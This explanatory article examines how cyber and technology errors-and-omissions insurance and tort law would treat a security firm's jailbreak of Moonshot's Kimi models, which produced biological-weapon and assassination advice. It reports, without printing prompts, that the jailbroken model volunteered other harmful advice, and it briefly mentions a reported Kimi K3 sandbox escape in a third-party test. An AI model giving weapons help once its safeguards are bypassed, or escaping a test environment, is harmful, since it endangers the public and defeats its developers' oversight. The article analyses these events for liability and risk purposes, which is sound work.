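# Insurance questions raised by the Moonshot Kimi bioweapon jailbreak

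## The Kimi jailbreak and the insurance question it raised

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, makes the Kimi family of large language models. It trains them to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with weapons. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Other safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs and monitoring what users do. A jailbreak uses only typed input to get past safeguards and induce a model to give answers that its developer trained it to refuse.

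In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard jailbroke two Kimi models and obtained advice on biological weapons. It warned Moonshot and says it heard nothing for weeks. On 30 September the trade magazine Insurance Business described the case as one that two common kinds of insurance policy do not yet address. Public reports mention no injury from the jailbreak, no claim against Moonshot and no policy that Moonshot holds, so applying policy terms to Kimi is hypothetical. The exercise is still useful because other companies build products on similar models, and many of them buy such policies.

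### What Mindgard found, and when Moonshot answered

Most of the public record comes from the BBC's reporting, relayed in bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Mindgard, an AI security testing firm, found that complex instructions could bypass the safeguards of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, a jailbroken Kimi gave unprompted recommendations on other harmful topics and became "inventive and creative". Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's own systems.

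This account establishes that the models gave advice on weapons, but not whether the advice would have worked, which anyone trying to put a value on the harm would need to know. Attempts at misuse do occur, though. As bdnews24.com also notes, the American developer Anthropic recently said it had disrupted attempts to use one of its models to help develop biological weapons.

The dates matter for insurance, since much in a policy turns on who knew what and when.

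| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mindgard's first email |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | |
| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot | 0 |
| About 3 August | Mindgard follows up | 7 |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes its findings in a blog post | 47 |
| September, exact day not public | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard | between 36 and 65 |
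| 30 September | Insurance Business publishes its article | 65 |

Mindgard's first email reached Moonshot at about the time the company released the weights of Kimi K3. Kimi models are open-weight, which means that Moonshot publishes their trained parameters so that others can download, run and alter them. K2.6 was already free to download. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, gave 27 July as the date by which Moonshot planned to release K3's weights. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that they arrived as promised, under a restrictive licence. A developer can add a filter to a service it hosts, but not to copies that other people have already downloaded. A quick reply to Mindgard might therefore have protected users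 of Moonshot's own service, but it would have done much less about the downloaded copies.

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed third-party scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard, and it has begun an internal review. *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026), from the Slovenian magazine Monitor, adds that the company regards outside checks as a key part of building safer tools. According to Fox News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026), Moonshot was in direct contact with Garraghan by 1 October. The company defended its models in an email to Mindgard, writing that they had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing.

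Moonshot's figure and Mindgard's finding can both be right. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses 99 in 100 requests of a certain kind and that attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts produce at least one answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who adjusts each attempt based on why the last one failed will usually do better. The refusal rate is an average over only the requests the developer thought to test, so it leaves out the ones a jailbreaker looks for. *When chatbots go off-script*, an undated article in the trade publication Insurance Business, raises the question of how disclosure to insurers should work if a model looks safe in evaluation but fails in use. An insurer that bases its price on the refusal rate is pricing ordinary use, with little information about determined misuse.

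Nor is the weakness peculiar to Moonshot. Garraghan told Fox News that Mindgard had seen the same problems in American models and called them a fundamental flaw in the technology. If so, an insurer cannot avoid the exposure by declining companies that use Chinese models. (A report from August 2026 that Kimi K3 had left a cyber-testing environment, which Anderson (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes Sandbox in Third-Party Test, Researchers Say*, covered for insurance readers, concerns a different event: another firm ran that test, and the UK's AI Security Institute attributed the result to the way the firm had configured the software.)

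### What Insurance Business argued

*Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed* (Rosanes, 2026) connects the jailbreak to insurance but gives little detail about policies. In the summary line, Rosanes writes that Moonshot's silence after the warning raises questions about AI safety controls which cyber and technology errors-and-omissions wordings (the text of the policies, including definitions and exclusions) "have yet to answer". In the magazine's Australian edition, Rosanes instead describes them as questions that brokers, who arrange cover for companies, cannot yet answer.

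The two versions are not equivalent, because one is about policy wording and the other is about what advisers know. A broker may be unable to tell a client whether a failed safeguard is insured even though a careful reading of the client's policy would settle it. A broker may also be confident about wording that a court later finds ambiguous. The claim about wording is stronger and more interesting, and anyone with copies of the relevant policies can check it.

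Both versions describe six weeks of silence without giving the dates. The count most likely runs from Mindgard's email on 27 July to its blog post on 12 September, which is 47 days, or five days more than six weeks. Counting from the follow-up email gives about 40 days. The actual silence may have been shorter or longer than either figure, because the date of the BBC's request is not public. Moonshot had been silent for about five weeks if the BBC approached it at the very start of September, or about nine if the BBC did so at the end of the month. That difference could matter for a policy with a reporting deadline. It does not affect the magazine's argument, because even five weeks is a long time to leave a warning about biological weapons unanswered.

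### From wording to payment

An insurance policy is a contract in which an insurer takes a premium and promises to pay for certain losses. Whether the insurer must pay for a particular loss depends on several parts of the wording, which lawyers tend to read in a settled order. Suppose, for example, that a software company is an integrator, meaning it builds another firm's model into its own product. It builds an open-weight model into a research assistant and sells the assistant to laboratories. An employee at one laboratory jailbreaks the assistant and circulates dangerous instructions. The laboratory suspends work, hires investigators, and sues the integrator for the resulting costs.

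The reading starts with the insuring agreement, the clause that specifies the kind of loss the insurer will pay for and the event that must occur first, called the trigger. Typical triggers are a "security failure" or a "wrongful act", which the policy usually defines at some length. If nothing that happened at the laboratory fits the definition, the integrator has no cover.

Insuring agreements come in two broad types. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as income lost while its systems are down. Third-party cover pays for claims that others bring against the policyholder. The laboratory's lawsuit is a third-party claim, while the integrator's cost of withdrawing and repairing the assistant would be a first-party loss. A company can easily have one type of cover for an event and lack the other.

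Third-party cover pays what the policyholder is legally obliged to pay, so if the integrator is not liable to the laboratory, the insurer has no damages to reimburse. Most such policies also pay for the policyholder's lawyers, which can be valuable when the claim is weak, because the integrator might spend a great deal on its defence even if it wins completely.

Exclusions remove part of the cover that the insuring agreement grants. An insurer may exclude certain types of harm, cause, or conduct by the policyholder. It may also add an endorsement, which is text that widens or narrows the standard policy's cover. In American and English law, the policyholder generally has to prove that its loss falls within the insuring agreement, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording against the party that drafted it, usually the insurer, though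 this counts for less where a large buyer negotiated the text through a broker. Vague wording is therefore more often a problem for the insurer when it is in an exclusion than when it is in the trigger, which the policyholder has to prove was met.

Even when no exclusion applies, an insurer can refuse to pay if the policyholder hasn't met the policy's conditions, such as answering the insurer's questions truthfully before the policy starts and reporting claims promptly. Timing is especially important because insurers mostly sell this kind of liability cover as claims-made policies, which cover claims first made while the policy is in force, whenever the error happened. If Moonshot's delay affects cover at all, it does so mainly through these conditions and through what a company must disclose when it applies for a policy.

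Only then does the amount come into it. The retention is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears itself, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. If *C* is the covered loss, *R* the retention and *L* the limit, then in the ordinary case

insurer's payment = min(*L*, max(0, *C* − *R*)).

Suppose the integrator has a limit of $2 million and a retention of $50,000. It settles with the laboratory for $1.8 million after spending $400,000 on lawyers, and the policy counts legal costs towards the limit, as these policies commonly do. The covered loss of $2.2 million, less the retention, is $2.15 million, so the insurer pays its limit of $2 million and the integrator bears $200,000. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, some insurers now also apply sub-limits, which are lower caps within the main limit, to losses that involve AI. With a sub-limit of $250,000, the integrator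 would bear $1.95 million even though it is insured.

On the facts so far, an insurance claim over the Kimi jailbreak would end before anyone had to consider the policy's exclusions. Mindgard tested the model and reported the result. No outsider has publicly demanded money from Moonshot, whose only clear expense is its own review. The exclusions would matter only after a later event, such as a user acting on what a jailbroken model produced, or a customer suffering a loss because a product containing the model failed in the same way.

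### Two kinds of policy

A cyber policy insures against losses and claims from security or privacy failures in computer systems. First-party cover commonly pays for forensic investigators, data restoration and income lost during an outage. Third-party cover pays for claims by people whose data the insured company exposed, and often for the cost of dealing with regulators. According to Ropes & Gray, the usual triggers are security incidents and personal data breaches. The firm concludes that a loss from an AI system's erroneous output will not usually trigger a cyber policy, because it considers such a loss an operational error rather than a cyber incident in the conventional sense.

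The law firm's reasoning applies better to mistakes than to jailbreaks. Its example is a chatbot that invents a fact without being attacked and exposes the business to a claim for defamation or misrepresentation. In a jailbreak, someone deliberately defeats a protective measure. That sounds much more like a security incident, although the person may have every right to use the system and may take no data from it. Whether it counts as one depends on how a given policy defines its terms.

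A technology errors-and-omissions (tech E&O) policy insures a technology firm against claims that its product or service failed or that the firm provided it negligently. It mostly covers third-party claims and is typically triggered by a wrongful act, which policies tend to define as a negligent act, error or omission in supplying technology. Tech E&O seems to fit the laboratory's lawsuit better than a cyber policy does, since the laboratory complains that the assistant did not work as it should have. Ropes & Gray agree that tech E&O policies are more relevant than cyber policies to losses from AI, but they do not regard cover as assured. The people who drafted the older policies did not have the probabilistic outputs of language models in mind, and insurers are increasingly adding exclusions aimed specifically at those outputs.

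Insurers often sell the two together, sometimes in a single document, which reduces the chance of two insurers each pointing to the other's policy. It doesn't close a gap that both sets of definitions share. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives *Moffatt v Air Canada* as a case where such a gap could open. A tribunal ordered the airline to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had made up. The firm says this kind of loss falls between existing kinds of policy. In its view, the loss is not a cyber incident, and whether it is covered by technology errors-and-omissions insurance, by general liability insurance or not at all often depends on policy wording older than the technology. Insurance Business advises buyers to combine cyber cover, technology errors-and-omissions cover and specialist AI cover, and warns that no single policy is a complete solution. That advice is sensible, but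 a buyer who follows it still needs to know which of the policies would pay for a jailbreak.

### Silent AI

Insurers use the term "silent AI" for AI risk in policies that neither expressly cover nor exclude it, by analogy with "silent cyber", the same problem that arose earlier with cyber risk. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through corporate networks around the world, and the drug maker Merck claimed for its losses under its property policies. Its insurers relied on an exclusion for warlike acts, whose wording long predated concerns about malware, and the litigation lasted for years before a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. The insurance market Lloyd's of London had meanwhile told its insurers to state in their policies whether they covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in 2020.

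Ropes & Gray point out that silent AI creates uncertainty for both insurers and policyholders. The insurer carries a risk it has neither measured nor priced. The policyholder may believe it is covered and find out otherwise when it makes a claim, or it may assume it isn't covered and never make a claim the insurer would have had to pay. The second mistake gets less attention, partly because it doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

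The analogy with silent cyber is useful but imperfect. Much of the worry over silent cyber concerned policies sold for other purposes, such as property cover, and insurers could move that risk to an existing specialist product. Rosanes's claim is about the specialist products. If cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies are silent on failed safeguards, insurers don't yet have an equally established product to move the risk to. Ropes & Gray report that dedicated AI liability policies are beginning to emerge, and describe that market as relatively immature.

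### The argument as premises

The argument behind Rosanes's summary line needs at least three premises, which are spelled out below. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. **Loss.** The failure of an AI safeguard can cause a loss of a kind that insurance pays for.
2. **Trigger.** The triggers in existing cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies do not clearly include such a failure.
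3. **Delay.** A company that leaves a warning unanswered worsens its position, or that of others who depend on its model, when one of them seeks cover.

The loss premise depends mostly on the law of liability. It is secure for mundane harms, such as the laboratory's suspended work, but much less secure for the catastrophic harms that make the Kimi case alarming. A person who used a jailbroken model to carry out an attack with a biological weapon would be committing a very serious crime, and a court might hold that person alone responsible. bdnews24.com reports that Garraghan and Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, both called for more effort to identify and prosecute those who misuse the technology. Prosecution would neither rule out nor establish a civil claim against a developer or an integrator. If no such claim could succeed, insurance would matter mainly for the cost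 of defending against it and for the company's own expenses.

The trigger premise is a claim about policy wordings, so it can be tested by comparing their definitions of "security failure" and "wrongful act" with what happens in a jailbreak. If a wording plainly includes failed safeguards, the premise is wrong for that wording, and the policyholder has at least a starting point for cover. If the wording plainly leaves them out, the premise is also wrong, because the uncertainty Rosanes complains of doesn't exist, but the policyholder has no cover. The premise also generalises across many insurers' forms, and it would be surprising if they all gave the same result.

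The premise about delay seems plausible for Moonshot, which knew of a specific weakness from 27 July if anyone there read the email. It is harder to assess for an integrator that had built Kimi into a product and heard of the problem only when Mindgard published on 12 September. An insurer might say that the integrator should have asked Moonshot sooner. The integrator could fairly reply that Moonshot had the warning 47 days before the integrator heard of the problem.

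## Who could be held liable when a jailbroken model helps someone cause harm

Third-party cover matters only when someone has, or claims to have, a legal right to money from the policyholder, so the first question is whom a victim could sue and on what grounds.

Suppose a customer buys the research assistant described above, which an integrator built on Kimi's open weights. The customer jailbreaks it, obtains advice on a biological weapon and carries out an attack that injures twenty people, one of whom sues. The attacker is plainly liable, but *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who misuse AI are often "judgment-proof", meaning they have too little money within a court's reach to pay the damages. So the survivor needs another defendant, and Moonshot is the obvious candidate.

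The most likely ground for a claim against Moonshot is negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, describes it as the only form of American tort liability (civil liability for wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers. The claim would fail unless the survivor proved that Moonshot owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach made a difference to what happened, that the link between the breach and the harm is close enough for the law to recognise, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

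### Duty and breach

A survivor suing Moonshot would start from the general rule that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury owes reasonable care to the people it might injure, including strangers. Moonshot would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because it trained Kimi to refuse requests for help with bioweapons.

Moonshot would argue that the law seldom makes one person responsible for controlling another. Judges also sometimes rule out a duty for public policy reasons. Ramakrishnan cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which advises judges to review such claims before a jury hears them if the defendant did something as ordinary as selling a car or a gun. Some in the AI industry believe developers should not be liable for misuse of their models. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible but leaves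 open how far the duty should extend.

OpenAI is using a defence of this kind in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A failure-to-warn claim depends on the developer being able to see the conversation. It would be weak against Moonshot when somebody runs a downloaded copy of Kimi, because Moonshot sees nothing. The survivor could avoid this problem by basing the claim on the release of the weights, which was Moonshot's own act.

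On breach, American courts often borrow a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Adapted to a single precaution, it makes the omission negligent if

*B* < Δ*P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*P* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose that a filter for dangerous biology requests costs $3 million and that an attack would cause $10 billion of harm. The filter is then worth having if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 3 in 10,000. Nobody can measure a change that small. In practice the argument would probably turn to what other developers do, and the survivor would say that some of them add filters and monitoring to refusal training. The survivor would also point to the unanswered warning.

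Moonshot would reply that every developer's safeguards fail. Garraghan has said this of American models, and Ramakrishnan quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as saying it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Weil and colleagues expect claimants to struggle, because preventing misuse is largely an unsolved technical problem and it is hard to show that a reasonable precaution would have stopped the injury. However, common practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for not having working radios, although most tugs had none.

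Ramakrishnan's proposal would make breach easier to prove in some cases. A claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. A jailbroken answer may not count as a malfunction, because a person might also be fooled by a cleverly disguised question. It looks more like a malfunction if the model then volunteers advice on other harmful topics, as Garraghan says Kimi did.

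### Whether the model made a difference

The survivor must next show that the injury would probably not have happened without the model's help. Moonshot would argue that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on this point.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks in an equipped laboratory without instruction. Together, the tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use ordinary internet resources but no language models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers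 arranged for these models to run without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the test was closer to using a jailbroken model than to ordinary use.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly, and got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

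For a defendant this is close to ideal evidence, since the control group had exactly the alternative sources that the defence relies on. It is possible to put a rough number on how much it helps. If people with a model succeed *R* times as often as people without one, then on simplifying assumptions the share of the successes among model users that would not have happened without the model is

1 − 1/*R*.

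A civil claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, which requires a share above one half and therefore an *R* above 2. American courts have used this doubling of risk as a rule of thumb in toxic exposure cases. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. An *R* of 1.42 gives a share of about 30%, which is too low, but the top of the interval gives about 62%, which would be enough. The trial's results therefore support the defence but don't rule out the survivor's case.

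It also tested models from mid-2025. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so the results may understate what a newer model adds.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a more worrying conclusion with even older models. They argue that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They talked with three models from 2024 and judged the technical guidance accurate. They also dispute the common assumption that developing biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down.

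Brent and McKelvey assessed the quality of the advice, whereas Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could carry out laboratory work with advice available. Hong's study is closer to the question a court would ask, but its participants were ordinary volunteers, and a determined attacker might persist for much longer than eight weeks. A claimant would probably use Brent and McKelvey's evidence to show that the advice could have worked, and look elsewhere for proof that this attacker needed it.

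The best proof would be the attacker's own conversations with the model. A log showing that the attacker was stuck for a month until the model found the mistake would be stronger evidence than any average. It would also address the argument that the information was available elsewhere, because the question is what this attacker would have done without the model. American courts can order companies to hand over such records. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in British Columbia, with most redactions removed. But if the attacker ran Kimi on a private computer and wiped the disk, there may be no log to disclose.

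This defence also works unusually well in biology cases, because laboratory work is difficult even with good instructions. Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) relays the BBC's report that the jailbroken models also explained how to assassinate people. Killing one person takes less technical skill than making a bioweapon, and a plan for a particular victim might be easier to trace to the model that wrote it.

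### The criminal's own act

Even if the model made a difference, Moonshot would argue that it was not the proximate, or legal, cause of the harm because the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. It has helpful precedents. After terrorists used fertiliser bombs to attack the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, the owner of the World Trade Center and victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing among other things that the companies could have made the product harder to detonate. Federal appeals courts rejected both claims in the late 1990s, partly because the bombers' crimes were too remote from the manufacturers' conduct. A jailbreak adds another deliberate step, since the attacker has to defeat the safeguard before committing the crime.

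The survivor would reply that an intervening crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. For example, a burglary does not excuse a locksmith who fitted a useless lock. In 2003 a federal judge in New York used similar reasoning in refusing to dismiss claims against the airlines and Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001. The claimants said Boeing's cockpit doors were too easy to break through.

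Refusal training is more like the cockpit door than the fertiliser because it exists to stop people with bad intentions, so the survivor has a respectable argument. But the 2003 ruling only allowed the claims to continue, while the fertiliser decisions ended the claims in those cases. A court worried about making software developers liable for terrorism could easily follow the fertiliser decisions.

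### Damage

The survivor's physical injuries are a kind of damage that negligence law compensates. The laboratory in the earlier example, which lost money when it suspended work, would have much more trouble suing Moonshot. Ramakrishnan explains that developers owe a duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. The laboratory would do better to sue the integrator for breach of contract, unless the contract excludes such losses.

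This makes the risk awkward to insure. Negligence law readily compensates injuries from a catastrophic attack, but causation is hard to prove. A suspended laboratory can easily show what caused its losses, but negligence law mostly doesn't compensate losses of that kind.

### What American courts have decided so far

The most important ruling on chatbots and harm came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for some of the claims and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict.

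Claims about violence against other people are at an earlier stage. One group of suits concerns a man who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Courthouse News, the executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court. A separate federal suit also alleges that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case over similar litigation in state court. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

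The February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight victims and injured 27 other people. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI could have prevented it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). Harrison Dupré counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge alone (*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). A disclosure order in that litigation gives the families evidence but does not decide liability. In the Florida State University litigation, a widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

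Moonshot could also raise the free-speech defence, since Kimi's advice consists of words. The defence failed in an extreme case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the manual's publisher. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended to help criminals. Moonshot's position is very different because it trained Kimi to refuse them.

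None of these rulings holds a chatbot developer liable for a user's violence, but they show that such claims can proceed far enough to become expensive to defend. A defendant with cover for legal costs would want its insurer involved well before a verdict.

### Product liability

A product liability claim would let the survivor focus on the model instead of Moonshot's conduct. A commercial seller is generally liable for injuries that its defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. American claimants may not be able to use this rule. Software may count as a service rather than a product, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled the matter. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download also may not count as a commercial seller, because it may not have sold anything. Weil and colleagues add that even when product liability applies, courts judge claims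 about defective design or warnings by tests of reasonableness that resemble negligence.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which could help a claimant whose case rests on a jailbreak. But the preamble also states that information is not a product, and Moonshot would argue that the dangerous advice was only information.

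The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Moonshot might struggle to use that exclusion because it is a business, and because the restrictive licence on Kimi K3 may mean the model is not free and open-source software. An integrator that sells a product containing Kimi could not use the exclusion for that product, even if Moonshot could use it for the weights.

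The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Moonshot released K2.6 and K3 before then, so claims about those releases would probably fall under the older rules from 1985. An integrator that launches a Kimi-based product in 2027 can expect the directive to apply.

Some scholars would go further and make developers strictly liable for certain harms, meaning liable without proof of fault or defect. Weil and colleagues favour this for a subset of AI harms, together with compulsory insurance for some uses. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects on insurance grounds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers must also insure against the same injuries, society pays for two layers of insurance,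 and companies raise their prices to cover the second. Geistfeld argues that potential victims could end up worse off unless strict liability improves their safety enough to justify the expense.

The argument is persuasive for everyday injuries to a product's customers, who pay the higher prices and receive the duplicated cover. It is less persuasive for the twenty people in the hypothetical attack, who may never have paid for an AI product. But strict liability is also difficult for insurers because, as Ramakrishnan points out, a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that its developer would find it hard to foresee them or insure against them. The law is unsettled enough that the American Law Institute (ALI), which publishes the Restatements, has begun a project on civil liability for AI. The ALI lists both Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as participants.

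### Weights that cannot be recalled

Moonshot cannot recall the copies of Kimi on other people's machines the way a carmaker can recall a faulty car. Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversibly giving the world all of a model's capabilities, including any that retraining might later bring out.

A court cannot sensibly blame Moonshot for failing to recall weights it has no power to recall, so the question of fault shifts to what the company did before the release. The court can ask whether a company that knew it could not undo the release should have tested more thoroughly or waited. Mindgard's first email arrived on 27 July, the day Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. If someone at the company read it in time, a short delay would have been an easy precaution. If nobody did, the survivor would have to argue that Moonshot should have found the weakness itself. Against this, a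 court may weigh the benefits of open release, such as letting outside researchers inspect a model closely.

The survivor might also argue that Moonshot should have left dangerous material out of the training data. That precaution suits open weights better than refusal training does, because someone who removes the refusals would still have to teach the model the missing material.

Moonshot could reply that legitimate science needs much of the same material. If the company filtered a later model's training data in this way, the survivor would want to cite that as evidence that it should have done so earlier. In American federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that earlier conduct was negligent or an earlier product defective, but may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

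### Four possible defendants

Insurance Journal (2026) notes that publishing K3's weights lets developers download, alter and host the model. Each of those activities can add a defendant.

**Moonshot** made the model and chose to publish it, so the survivor can criticise its testing, its safeguards and the release itself. Its best defences are that the attacker committed a crime and, if somebody altered the weights before the attack, that the dangerous model was no longer the one it had released. Ramakrishnan discusses a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable for the resulting misdiagnosis. That example would be of limited help to Moonshot, because the deliberate removal of safeguards is easier to foresee than a particular university's carelessness.

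**A company hosting the weights** may only store the files for others to download. In the United States, it would then probably invoke the federal law that protects online services from many claims over material that others upload. If the company instead runs Kimi on its own computers and sells access, it can filter requests, keep logs and suspend users. That control makes a negligence claim much stronger, particularly for an attack after 12 September, when Mindgard's findings became public.

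**The integrator** sold the research assistant to the attacker, so it is the most likely of the four to face product liability. It also chose to offer Kimi to people working in biology, who could be expected to make dangerous requests as well as do valuable research. It can argue that it relied on Moonshot's safeguards, but a court may ask whether it tested them or added its own. A misuse defence has limits here too. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI has blamed the user's misuse of ChatGPT in a suit over a teenager's suicide. That argument is stronger against the user's family than against a bystander who never used the product.

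**Someone who removed the safeguards** and published the altered copy would look the most blameworthy after the attacker, especially if they advertised the copy as willing to answer anything. But they may be anonymous, uninsured and unable to pay. A researcher who altered the model for a controlled experiment and kept the copy private would look much less blameworthy. An attacker who used an altered copy would not have needed a jailbreak, so the weakness Mindgard found might be irrelevant to the claim.

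### Collecting from a Chinese developer

Even if the survivor has a good claim against Moonshot, an American court must first have jurisdiction over the company. Selling subscriptions in the state where the attack occurred would do more to establish jurisdiction than posting weights for anyone in the world to download. China does not accept service of foreign lawsuits by post, so the survivor would normally have to send the papers through a Chinese government authority, which can take many months. Chinese law also restricts companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, which could prevent the survivor from obtaining Moonshot's internal test results.

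A survivor who won a judgment against Moonshot would still have to collect it. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments in recent years, but a large award against a prominent AI company would be harder to enforce. The survivor would do better to look for assets outside China, such as payments that American customers owe Moonshot.

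Suing a Chinese manufacturer can be slow, as the litigation over defective Chinese drywall shows. The drywall corroded wiring and other metal in American homes, and the litigation began in 2009. Taishan Gypsum, one of the main manufacturers, initially ignored the suits and lost by default. It didn't agree to a settlement until 2019, when it accepted one for $248 million. Meanwhile, homeowners pursued the builders and suppliers, who were much easier to bring to court.

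An integrator in the survivor's own country could be in the same position as those builders. Suppose a jury awards $10 million and assigns 80% of the fault to the attacker, 10% to Moonshot and 10% to the integrator. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the integrator owes $1 million. In a state that applies joint and several liability to such a case, the survivor can collect the full $10 million from the integrator, which would then have to seek the other $9 million from the attacker and Moonshot.

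Through subrogation, an insurer that pays on the integrator's behalf can normally take over the integrator's right to recover the money from Moonshot. That right is worth little if Moonshot's licence disclaims liability or if the insurer cannot collect from the company. An insurer should therefore charge more to cover a product built on Kimi than one built on an equally safe model whose developer it could realistically sue.

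## Whether a jailbreak is a "security failure" under a cyber policy

Whether a jailbreak triggers a cyber policy depends on how the insurer defines "security failure" or a similar phrase. Two published policy forms illustrate the difficulty.

### Two published definitions

The first is a policy that Coalition (2026), which arranges cyber cover on behalf of Allianz and other insurers, issued to the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England for the year to June 2026. A security failure there means "the failure of security of computer systems" with at least one of four results:

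1. Software or data suffers loss or damage.
2. Malicious code passes from the policyholder's systems to someone else's.
3. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, hits the policyholder.
4. Someone gains access to the systems or uses them "in a manner that is not authorised by you".

The second form is Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Policy* (2019), a sample from a large insurer. Its trigger is "a failure in Network Security, including the failure to prevent a Malicious Computer Act". Network security means whatever the policyholder, or someone acting for it, does to protect its computer systems. A malicious computer act includes "unauthorized access to or use of a Computer System" if the access or use is malicious or fraudulent.

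| Condition | Coalition | Chubb |
|---|---|---|
| What has to fail | The security of computer systems | Activities that protect computer systems |
| Whose systems | The policyholder's, or a vendor's under a written contract | The same |
| What has to follow | One of the four results | Nothing further, except for some types of loss |
| Does the intruder's intent matter? | No | Yes, if the policyholder relies on a malicious computer act |
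| Is a suspected failure enough? | Yes, for the cost of responding | Yes, for the cost of responding |

Neither form defines "unauthorized access" separately. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) coded 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They use this gap as an example of unclear cover, asking whether a cyber insurer would have to treat manipulative text typed into a language model as unauthorized access to a computer system.

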